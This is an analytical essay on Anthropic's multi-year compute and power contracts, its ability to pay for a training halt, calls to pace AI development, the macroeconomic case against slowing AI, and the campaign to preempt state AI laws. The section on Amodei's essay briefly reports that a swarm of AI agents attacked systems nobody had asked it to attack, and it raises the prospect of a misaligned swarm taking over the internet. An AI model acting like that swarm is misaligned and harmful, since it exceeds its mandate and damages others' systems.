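The three cloud contracts most clearly lock Anthropic in. It owes the minimum sums "regardless of actual usage", and if it spends less with Google or Amazon, it must pay them most or all of the difference. The contracts with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI look as large as the Google contract but bind Anthropic far less. The first cost $1.25 billion a month, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). With later additions, the bill should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. Once the initial terms end in January and March 2027, either company can leave on 90 days' notice, so by the middle of that year Anthropic could be free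 of the contracts, or SpaceXAI could have withdrawn the chips.

The longest commitments are for power. Some contracts for dedicated electricity and data centres run for 20 years, require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the capacity, and pass on fuel costs without a cap. Some of the planned sites will burn natural gas. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre company's power payments. In 2025, the company had asked the US government to make such power easier to build. Anthropic's Broadcom chip leases last five years, so it will still owe payments under a 20-year power contract long after those leases end.

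### Why the published totals differ

Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments at $542–567 billion, made up of $417 billion in contracts and the $125–150 billion estimate for later TPU compute. Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which can't be right, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to only about $105 billion at that date.

Two days later, Parekh put the total at about $800 billion. The SpaceXAI contracts and the Anthropic Direct leases probably explain most of the difference from Forlini's range. Together they come to $245.7 billion, which would raise that range to $788–813 billion and matches the roughly $245 billion of obligations that Anthropic reported adding after June. However, the first SpaceXAI contracts date from May and may already have been in the earlier figures. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions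 in compute*, put the total at up to $750 billion, including $475 billion for cloud services.

Anthropic left the total for its commitments blank in October. The amended prospectus puts it at $895.4 billion, substantially all for compute and infrastructure. This excludes the later TPU compute, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts at $150–175 billion rather than $125–150 billion. Including that compute brings the total above $1 trillion. Without the TPU estimate, the components of the earlier $800 billion figure add up to only about $663 billion, so the earlier accounts must have missed some leases, or Anthropic must have signed more.

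About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is for arrangements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions before they start, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). The SpaceXAI contracts probably make up a good part of that. The remaining $682 billion in firm commitments is about ten times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

### How fast revenue has to grow

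When the payments fall due matters more than their total. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and to incur nearly half of the $895.4 billion total before the end of 2030.

The following calculation starts from the second quarter, when revenue was $11.6 billion, compute cost $5.6 billion and operating profit about $1 billion. All other costs, such as staff, were therefore about $5 billion. Suppose that revenue is multiplied by the same factor g every quarter, that Anthropic buys no compute beyond what it has scheduled, and that it receives cash as it earns revenue. The year in question begins one quarter after the second quarter ended, so revenue during it is

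11.6 × (g² + g³ + g⁴ + g⁵) billion dollars

| What revenue has to cover | Revenue needed in the year | Growth needed per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduled payments alone | $70 billion | 12% |
| The payments, and other costs at their second-quarter level | $90 billion | 20% |
| Enough to keep compute at 48 cents per dollar of revenue | $145 billion | 36% |

Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, faster than any of these rates, but other costs had also risen, to about $7.7 billion. If the calculation starts from the third quarter and uses those costs, revenue has to grow by about 16% a quarter to cover all costs in the year. That is a third of the latest growth rate, though it would still mean an 80% increase in a year.

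After that the scheduled payments rise. If Anthropic incurs about $448 billion by the end of 2030, it will incur about $116 billion a year over the remaining three and a quarter years. If other costs stay at $31 billion a year, annual revenue would have to reach $147 billion, a little over twice its third-quarter rate, and stay there to cover the total. Anthropic may well manage this, since its revenue grew fourteenfold in a year. But it expects growth to slow, and wrote in the prospectus that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

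Anthropic's customers have not made comparable commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than a sixth of the payments it must make in the year from October. It is trying to narrow the gap by offering businesses lower prices if they commit to fixed minimums for several years.

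### A one-year halt

If Anthropic had stopped training and releasing new models for a year from 1 October 2026 but kept selling its existing ones, the $69.8 billion would still have fallen due. If other costs had stayed at their third-quarter level, total costs would have been about $100 billion. Anthropic's profit or loss would then have depended on what customers did.

| Revenue during the halt | Revenue | Shortfall |
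|---|---|---|
| Grows 10% a quarter, because rivals have stopped too | $87 billion | $14 billion |
| Stays at the third-quarter level | $68 billion | $33 billion |
| Falls steadily to half, because customers move to rivals | $51 billion | $50 billion |

(With revenue and other costs at second-quarter levels, the shortfall in the middle row would be $43 billion.)

Anthropic could cover any of the shortfalls in the table. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Before fees, the share sale that closed on 20 November raised another $91.6 billion, and a private sale to seven companies raised $26 billion. Anthropic (2026) listed the buyers in the private sale as Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. The cash, investments and proceeds from both sales total about $250 billion, five times the largest shortfall.

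The figures may be too pessimistic. Chips that no longer train models can answer customers' queries, and Anthropic has said that it has more demand than it can serve, so a halt could raise revenue for a few months. Anthropic could also save up to $37 billion a year from mid-2027 by giving notice to SpaceXAI, if the schedule includes those payments in full. It can defer some spending too, because its stated strategy for Anthropic Direct is to secure buildings early and commit to most of the chips later. However, the reported terms of the cloud contracts mention no right to resell capacity, which would be the most useful right in a halt.

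The larger risk is that customers don't return after the halt. If revenue stayed at half its third-quarter level, Anthropic would lose about $113 billion a year and run out of money around the middle of 2029, unless it cancelled contracts or raised more. It could therefore meet its contracts through a year's delay, but not through a lasting loss of market share.

Some of Anthropic's credit would also become harder to use during a halt. Google has offered up to $20 billion of further financing, but part of it depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer that part if revenue misses its target. The offer may already be smaller, since it falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the public offering, and Google was among the buyers in the private sale. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, released in steps of $5 billion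 as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones. Both offers are tied to growth, so Anthropic would lose access to some of this money if it slowed down, when it would need it most. Broadcom has a separate credit line for Anthropic's rent, worth up to $42 billion.

This financing has made Anthropic's expansion much easier. In August, before the share sale, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that money was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Cheap credit in good times helps a developer keep growing, but it also means larger bills later if the developer wants to stop.

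### "Pacing the Frontier"

Six weeks before the prospectus appeared, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

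His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify that each side complies.

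Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did, but made no such commitment to limit progress. Amodei wrote that some of the coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

Pacing is much milder than the halt in the worked example, since Amodei says explicitly that training would continue. He wants developers to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful. He also expected that developers would lose no commercial advantage in a coordinated slowdown.

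In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

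The prospectus is harder to reconcile with the essays. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic would accept evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Mowshowitz also identifies the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to speed up the research that produces better AI. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In September, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

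The two positions don't strictly contradict each other. A speed limit could allow AI to do much of the research while humans still decide when to train the next model, and Amodei's November proposal is aimed at full recursive self-improvement. But Anthropic told investors that it needs this kind of acceleration to compete, while the public heard that it might be too dangerous to pursue. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Rijo reported that Anthropic added text on AI safety in the November amendment.

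### Contracts or competition

Critics can cite Anthropic's contracts to explain why it refuses to slow down unilaterally. A company that owes $70 billion in a year, and considerably more in later years, needs rising sales, which it gets by releasing new models. Anthropic's statement that it must expand revenue rapidly supports this reading, as do the conditions that Google and Amazon attached to their financing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while it prepared to sell shares and advertised a potential market of $30 trillion. On this view, Anthropic is a poor judge of how fast the industry should go.

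Competition could produce the same refusal to stop without any contracts. A developer that stops while its rivals continue will lose customers, researchers and influence over the rules. Amodei has long argued that a safety-minded company does more good as one of the leading developers, where others copy its practices. He dates that thinking to Anthropic's founding, years before the company owed hundreds of billions of dollars.

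The timing also suggests that the contracts were not the main cause of the chief executive's views. Anthropic's commitments multiplied during 2026, yet he moved towards supporting a slowdown, the opposite of what one would expect if the commitments had been shaping his views. This evidence is only moderately strong, because he risks very little by calling for a slowdown that depends on others, and one that binds every rival would protect Anthropic's revenue.

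Anthropic should welcome a limit on all developers if competition is the main thing keeping it from slowing down. It should resist even a common limit if the main obstacle is its compute contracts, because the payments would fall due regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic has asked for common limits, which supports the competition explanation. But it hasn't asked for a cap on compute or a halt to training, the measures that would most threaten its ability to pay. Its support for pacing is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a stricter law.

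The worked example also suggests that Anthropic could pay for a year's halt in 2027 if its leaders thought one necessary, since it would have $250 billion available and a shortfall of at most $50 billion. Its new shareholders could not easily stop a halt, because the founders keep control through a special class of share. Anthropic's main reasons for not halting alone must therefore be what it would lose to rivals and its belief that they would be less careful.

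The contracts make that loss much more expensive. Without them, a developer that fell behind could cut its spending to match its lower revenue. Anthropic would still have to pay most of its bills, and in the worst case above it would be insolvent within three years. This gives it a reason to fear second place that is unrelated to safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to the front to set an example also pushes everyone else to race. If rivals have signed similar contracts, each has the same reason not to be the one that slows down.

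The balance between the two explanations is likely to shift as the payments grow. A limit on growth that cost Anthropic $14 billion in 2027 could cost several times as much in 2030, when the annual payments would be far higher and the company may already have spent the money from the share sale.

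## The argument that slowing AI would halt the economy

Most of what Anthropic owes will go to cloud companies, chip makers, builders and power suppliers, which would also lose business if developers slowed down. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had ruled out a federal bailout for AI, went further, arguing that the whole American economy would suffer. This is a new argument for the last of the developers' five steps, that government should clear the way. It depends on how much companies are spending rather than on the scaling premise.

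### Two statements by David Sacks

Sacks made the earlier statement on 24 November 2025, the day Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme for using AI in federal research. He cited a Wall Street Journal report that AI investment had supplied nearly half of American growth in the first half of the year. A reversal would risk recession, he wrote, and "We can't afford to go backwards." (Jain, in *David Sacks Clarifies He Remains Opposed To AI Bailouts*, has "nearly half" of GDP rather than of its growth, which would be about $15 trillion.)

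Some readers took the post as support for a bailout because it came less than three weeks after OpenAI's finance chief raised the idea of a federal backstop. Sacks replied the next day that he was "puzzled" by this reading, didn't think a bailout was needed and had already opposed one, which fits what he had written before. But his premise supports a rescue as much as it supports light regulation. If a fall in AI investment would cause a recession, the government has the same reason to prevent that fall whether it comes from a new law or a loss of confidence.

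Sacks left his White House post in March 2026. On 3 May he wrote that AI might be unpopular in polls but growth was not, and that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He attributed 75% of first-quarter growth to AI and expected the trend to continue. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) reports that Sacks had made a similar case to technology leaders and lawmakers while in office.

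The November statement was about a reversal of investment, and the May statement was about stopping progress. A company can keep building data centres to serve more users with the models it already has, so evidence about investment doesn't necessarily support a claim about progress.

### What AI investment adds to growth

The 75% comes from official statistics. According to the first estimate, the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.0% in the first quarter of 2026, and spending on information-processing equipment, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points of that, or 76%. Other figures Bove gives show how misleading such a share can be. Business investment as a whole contributed only 1.48 points, less than its technology component alone, because the rest shrank. Consumer spending contributed another 1.08 points, which brings the total for the two to 128% of growth, so other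 items must have subtracted 28%.

Imports are one of those items. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it from what people buy:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

C is consumer spending, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports. The first three include spending on foreign goods, so imports are subtracted. Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers, including $70 million on imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million, so GDP rises by $30 million. Counting only the investment would make the servers' contribution to GDP look more than three times as large as it was.

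Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them, and much of the server assembly also happens abroad. Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that American server imports almost doubled in the first nine months of 2025, with Mexico and Vietnam as the main suppliers. After subtracting imports, they attributed about 20% of growth in that period to technology investment. Goldman Sachs chief economist Jan Hatzius put the effect of AI investment on 2025 growth at "basically zero", according to TechRadar's *'Basically zero'*.

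The 1.52 points also include spending unrelated to AI. Knightley points out in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* that information-processing equipment includes medical instruments and photocopiers. Research spending includes the search for new drugs. Some of the remaining spending would have happened without the boom. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning research group, calculated that similar categories added about 0.4 points to growth in an average year between 2007 and 2019. He argues in EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, a briefing from early 2026, that only the excess over that amount can reasonably count as the effect of AI.

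It is harder to know what companies and lenders would have done with the money otherwise. Business investment outside technology fell year on year for six quarters in a row, up to early 2026. Knightley, who works for the bank ING, thinks the technology boom displaced it. EPI attributes the fall to uncertainty about tariffs, deportations and the independence of the central bank, and to pressure on interest rates. If Knightley is right, some of the displaced projects would return when data-centre construction slowed, but if EPI is right, little would fill the gap. The forecasting firm Pantheon found that corporate investment in equipment would have fallen without AI (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*), but this fits either explanation.

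In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) tried to correct for imports and unrelated spending. They counted software, data centres, power facilities and computers, but left out general research. They then subtracted net imports of computers and parts, scaled down to exclude consumer goods. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their results for two quarters. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips for the third quarter of 2026.

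| Estimate | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points, or 35% of growth |
| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | – | Close to zero |

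For the quarter that Sacks described, the corrected share is therefore a little under half of his 75%. Knightley rounds his own 36% down to about a third, because some of the software and computers he counts are for ordinary offices. These corrections may be slightly too large. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that official statistics can misclassify AI servers and miss income that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad.

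AI's share of growth also depends on how fast the rest of the economy is growing. In the last quarter of 2025, the economy grew at an annual rate of only 0.2%, according to the latest estimate. AI's contribution of 0.14 percentage points would be about 70% of that, even though it was far smaller than AI's contribution in the following quarter.

The latest data don't support Sacks's forecast that the trend would continue. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the revision to AI construction, software and consumer spending. In the first estimate, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4%. But Chinn found that AI-related imports subtracted about as much from growth as the investment added, so most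 of the 4.3% came from elsewhere. His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic work.

Home building shrank at a rate of 3.3% in the same quarter, and Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that data centres crowded it out.

### A $10 trillion fall in share prices

AI also supports growth through the stock market, because people who own shares spend more when their shares rise. Optimism about AI was the main driver of share prices in the year to September 2026, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). Bivens thinks this effect on spending matters more than AI investment does. His calculation of what would happen if prices fell runs as follows:

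1. Investors were paying about $40 for each dollar of companies' annual earnings. A return to $30, slightly above the average for 1989–2019, would be a fall of a quarter.
2. American households own about $40 trillion of shares, so they would lose $10 trillion.
3. People cut their spending by about 2 cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, which makes $200 billion.
4. That is about 0.65% of GDP.

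Bivens expects that a fall of this size within a year would slow growth considerably but wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. He then adds the excess AI investment, which he put at 0.35 points in the first half of 2025. If the fall and the loss of that investment both happened quickly, the economy would lose about a point of growth, which he considers close to the threshold for a recession.

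The 2-cent figure is the least certain. Knightley cites Federal Reserve research in which the richest fifth of households spend only 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while everyone else spends 7.5 cents. Because rich households now own an even larger share of wealth, he assumes an average of 1.5 cents, which would reduce the loss to $150 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP. The loss would be $350 billion, or 1.1%, using the same research's figure of 3.5 cents for 1990–2005.

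Chinn reached a more worrying result in *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (Econbrowser, 2026). He used a study that attributes about half of the growth in consumption in 2025 to rising wealth. He calculated that if household wealth only kept pace with inflation in 2026, GDP growth would fall by about two-thirds of a percentage point. A 7% fall in share prices in the second half of the year would be enough to cause that. Bivens estimates that it would take a 25% fall to cause the same loss.

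Neither calculation allows for a government response. In EPI's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy*, Bivens recommends lower interest rates and aid to struggling families, the usual remedies for a recession. The central bank had less room to cut rates by late 2026, since consumer prices in October were 3.8% higher than a year before. But with inflation that high and the economy growing at 4.3%, a modest loss of demand would help lower inflation, as higher interest rates are meant to do.

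### Training, building and using AI

A law or an agreement between companies could slow the training of larger models, the building of data centres, or the use of AI. Each of these activities enters GDP differently, as Carpinelli and colleagues explain.

| Activity | How it enters GDP | First effect of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Training larger models | As research investment, if the developer records it that way | Chips become free for other work |
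| Building data centres | As investment in buildings and equipment, minus imports | Builders and chip makers lose orders |
| Using AI | As consumer spending, exports or government purchases, while business use counts only through what the business sells | Developers and cloud companies lose revenue |

The growth figures that Sacks and his critics argue over mainly reflect building. Training is part of the research spending in his 1.52 points, but it is small relative to the whole economy. Anthropic's entire computing bill for the third quarter of 2026, for training and inference, was $9.9 billion, a little over 0.1% of American GDP for the quarter.

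Using AI may soon add as much to GDP as building data centres. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and $0.2 million a year to run. Cloud companies advertised such racks for rent at $6.6–10.1 million a year. At those prices, a fully used data centre repays its cost within about a year, so the services it sells could add as much to GDP each year as its construction did once. This estimate is probably optimistic, because large customers negotiate discounts and prices may fall as more capacity opens. Still, a law that limited training but not use would leave a large and growing part of AI's contribution to GDP unaffected.

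Data centres built for training can often serve users instead, as Anthropic's could if training were halted. When developers called for a slowdown in September 2026, the research firm Bernstein argued that slowing is not the same as pausing, and that demand for chips exceeded supply and came more from inference, according to Caixin's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026). If so, chips freed from training would still be used.

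That flexibility protects existing data centres better than it protects plans for new ones. Suppose a developer has 2 gigawatts of capacity, split evenly between training and serving users, and user demand grows by 50% a year. If the developer stops training, it can use the freed gigawatt to meet that growth for about 20 months without building anything.

A limit on training would reduce construction much more if it changed what investors expect. They are paying for data centres that will open in 2029 partly because they think the models of 2029 will do work that present models can't. Without those models, investors would have to recover their costs from the customers that existing models can attract. A permanent cap on capability might well lead lenders to withdraw, unless existing models could still attract many new customers, but a delay of a few months for safety tests would hardly affect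 a 20-year lease.

If construction did fall, the published contributions to growth would understate the damage, because they measure how much spending rises from one quarter to the next. Level spending contributes nothing to growth, but if spending stopped, GDP would lose the entire domestic part of it. All technology investment was about 4% of GDP in 2025. The next table is based on three assumptions: AI accounts for half of that investment, half of AI spending goes on imports, and the rest of the economy adds 1.7 points to growth.

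| AI investment over one year | Effect on GDP | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 30% | +0.3 points | 2.0% |
| Stays level | 0 | 1.7% |
| Falls by a quarter | −0.25 points | 1.45% |
| Stops completely | −1.0 point | 0.7% |

A $10 trillion fall in share prices would take another 0.65 percentage points off growth. Combined with a complete stop to construction, it would leave almost no growth, even before counting the drop in spending by laid-off builders. Sacks's November warning about a reversal of investment is therefore plausible if the reversal is sudden and nearly total. His May statement is much harder to defend, because progress in AI could stop while construction stayed level. In that case, the economy in this example would grow by 1.7% instead of 2.0%.

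### How investors reacted to talk of slowing

The stock market provided a rough test of this argument after Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development on Saturday, September 12, 2026, and Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The market watchers quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) expected chip shares to fall only briefly, because demand for computing power still exceeded supply.

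On Monday morning an index of American chip makers fell by almost 6%. Nvidia lost more than 3%, and Intel and AMD lost between 5% and 6%. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, dropped 10% in Tokyo, and the chip-equipment maker ASML fell by more than 4%. Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which supply power equipment for data centres, also fell, according to iFeng's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). But Alphabet rose by almost 2%, Microsoft by 1.6% and Meta by 1.4%.

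In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) reported an explanation for the split from Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson. If progress slowed, Luria said, the big cloud companies would "all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell, as happened at Amazon when it cut back on warehouses after the pandemic. Those spending cuts would reduce Nvidia's sales.

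Sacks's argument depends on a link between training and construction, which Luria's prediction supplies. The prediction also implies that a fall in construction can be good for the companies that pay for it. Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected spending to continue because Meta and other developers would use a pause at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. If Ives is right, a slowdown by two developers would have little effect on construction, and only a limit on all developers would reduce it.

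The price movements are weak evidence about what a real slowdown would do. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel, and investors expected another interest rate increase that week, so shares might have fallen anyway. Luria also doubted that the developers were slowing down, since none had announced a halt to training. Shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu fell by 9%, which seems odd if investors expected Chinese companies to gain from American restraint, but Zhipu had just announced that it would raise $5 billion, partly by selling new shares.

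The loss was also small for the economy. The Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 1% that day, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). If all the shares that households own had fallen by as much, spending would have fallen by $8 billion by Bivens's method, or less than 0.03% of GDP.

Share prices fell again in the autumn, for reasons other than calls for a slowdown. Tangermann (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*, reported in December that Nvidia's shares had fallen sharply, pulling the American market down, and that circular deals between AI companies had added to fears of a bubble. Gary Gensler, a former head of the SEC, told CNN that heavy investment in a new technology plateaus and then retreats. He thought the only question was how severe the recession would be.

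Brown reported that consumer spending, adjusted for inflation, stalled in October. One month of data can't show whether share prices were the cause.

These fears weaken the growth argument against regulation, because circular deals and overinvestment could end the boom without any new law. The risk would increase if a government left developers alone and the companies kept borrowing.

### Sanders's reply and the limits of financial lock-in

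An interviewer on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* asked Bernie Sanders, a Vermont senator who wants to halt the construction of data centres, whether he knew that stopping all AI data centres tomorrow would cause an immediate recession. Sanders said he was well aware that AI affected the economy, but that companies should perhaps "have thought about that" before investing so much in a technology their own leaders called dangerous. "Reap what you sow," he added, according to Tangermann.

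Sanders has a good argument about incentives. If heavy investment protected an industry from regulation, each company would have a reason to invest more and sooner, and the most dangerous industries could buy the most protection. But his argument doesn't fully answer the concern about recession, because electricians and shop workers who didn't decide to build the data centres would lose their jobs too. Supporters of a halt would need a plan for these workers, such as reducing construction gradually or providing the aid that Bivens recommends. The question also described a more extreme measure than most proposals, which would leave existing data centres running.

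The sums at stake are large enough to create financial lock-in. In *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), David Roche estimates that the large American cloud companies and AI developers have $356 billion of long-term debt and $248 billion of lease liabilities. He also counts about $900 billion of further leases and $1.5 trillion of commitments to buy chips and data-centre capacity, all outside their balance sheets. The total is about $3 trillion, though it may count some capacity more than once, as with the totals for Stargate. Roche thinks the companies' investments in each other would spread losses from one to the next.

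Bivens was less worried about this. Early in 2026 he saw little sign that AI companies' finances were fragile, because they were paying for most of their investment out of profits. He compared the boom to the internet bubble, whose collapse in 2001 mainly hurt shareholders, rather than to the housing bubble, where unpaid mortgages brought down banks in 2008. Since then, Oracle has sold $10 billion of notes and Nvidia has guaranteed OpenAI's Ohio campus, so lenders and guarantors now have more to lose.

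The lock-in also varies between companies. In September the share prices of Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, three of the largest buyers of computing power, rose while those of their suppliers fell, which suggests that the three could slow construction without harming their shareholders. Chip makers, SoftBank and companies that borrowed to build data centres for others have much more to lose. A limit on training would hurt them mainly if it ended expectations of future demand, whereas a halt to construction would hurt them at once. The cost of a halt also rises with the size of the boom. If AI investment grew from 2% to 4% of GDP, with imports still making up half, a complete stop would reduce GDP by 2% instead of 1%.

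## The campaign against state AI laws

AI companies and their investors made several arguments against regulation, including that it would halt growth. In 2025 and 2026 they used these arguments mostly against state regulation. Congress had passed no binding safety rules for frontier developers, so such rules came from state legislatures, especially those of California and New York. The industry sought preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject.

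Preemption can take very different forms. Suppose one state requires developers to report a serious incident within three days, and Congress then sets a limit of fifteen. If the federal law is a floor, developers must still meet the three-day deadline in that state, but if it is a ceiling, fifteen days is enough everywhere. Congress could also impose a moratorium, which would stop states from enforcing their rules without creating a federal one, so nobody would have to report at all. Carnegie Endowment (2025) complained of a "conceptual confusion" in the debate over a proposed moratorium that would have blocked most state AI laws.

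Developers have a fair argument for a single federal rule. A company trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting policy for people who can't vote there. If federal law overrode state laws, the industry would also only have to persuade Congress rather than fifty state legislatures.

### Voluntary testing in exchange for relief

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House science office for relief from the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year (Lehane, 2025). It proposed that developers work with a federal office on a "purely voluntary" basis. Those that took part would share what they knew about risks and test models on secure government premises, and would be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. As an example of such rules, OpenAI cited California's SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed six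 months earlier. The bill would have required safety plans for models that cost over $100 million to train.

The 781 bills were proposals covering every kind of AI, and most had nothing to do with frontier models, whereas the request was fairly narrow.

OpenAI made nearly the same offer in October, in the letter that also asked for 100 gigawatts of new power a year. Developers that partnered with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, would be exempt from state laws on frontier safety. Lehane was happy for states to act as "laboratories for democracy" on child safety, AI literacy and job training. For those developers, non-binding federal testing would have replaced binding state laws. Neither offer included a penalty for a developer whose model failed a test.

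Google, like OpenAI, asked for preemption in March, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*. The free-market research group ICLE (2025) wanted Congress to override all state laws on how developers design and train models, but let states keep general laws such as those on consumer protection. It cited as precedent the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating fares and routes.

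When Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it "too blunt" and asked for a federal transparency standard, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025). A year later the company urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks that included independent safety tests for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). So Anthropic would accept preemption, but only with much stricter federal rules than OpenAI had offered to accept.

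### Congress refuses, and Trump signs an order

The House passed the ten-year ban in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had supported such a ban, according to Fortune (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Supporters tried again that autumn, seeking to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill. LawAI, a legal research group, thought the attempt unlikely to succeed, and Congress passed the bill without the moratorium. LawAI argued more broadly that preemption needs enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which requires a deal between parties that agree on very little.

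Trump then acted without Congress. A president can't cancel a state law, and even OpenAI had conceded in a footnote that preemption would take an act of Congress. The order he signed on 11 December 2025, published as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore relied on indirect pressure:

- The attorney general would create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
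- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of their federal broadband money, and agencies would consider similar conditions for other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
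- White House advisers would draft a preemption bill for Congress.

Despite the order, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers, later that month. In June 2026 Trump was still urging Congress to override the states, which would have been unnecessary if the order had been enough. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threat of lawsuits and lost grants may have discouraged some legislators from proposing new laws, but that is hard to observe.

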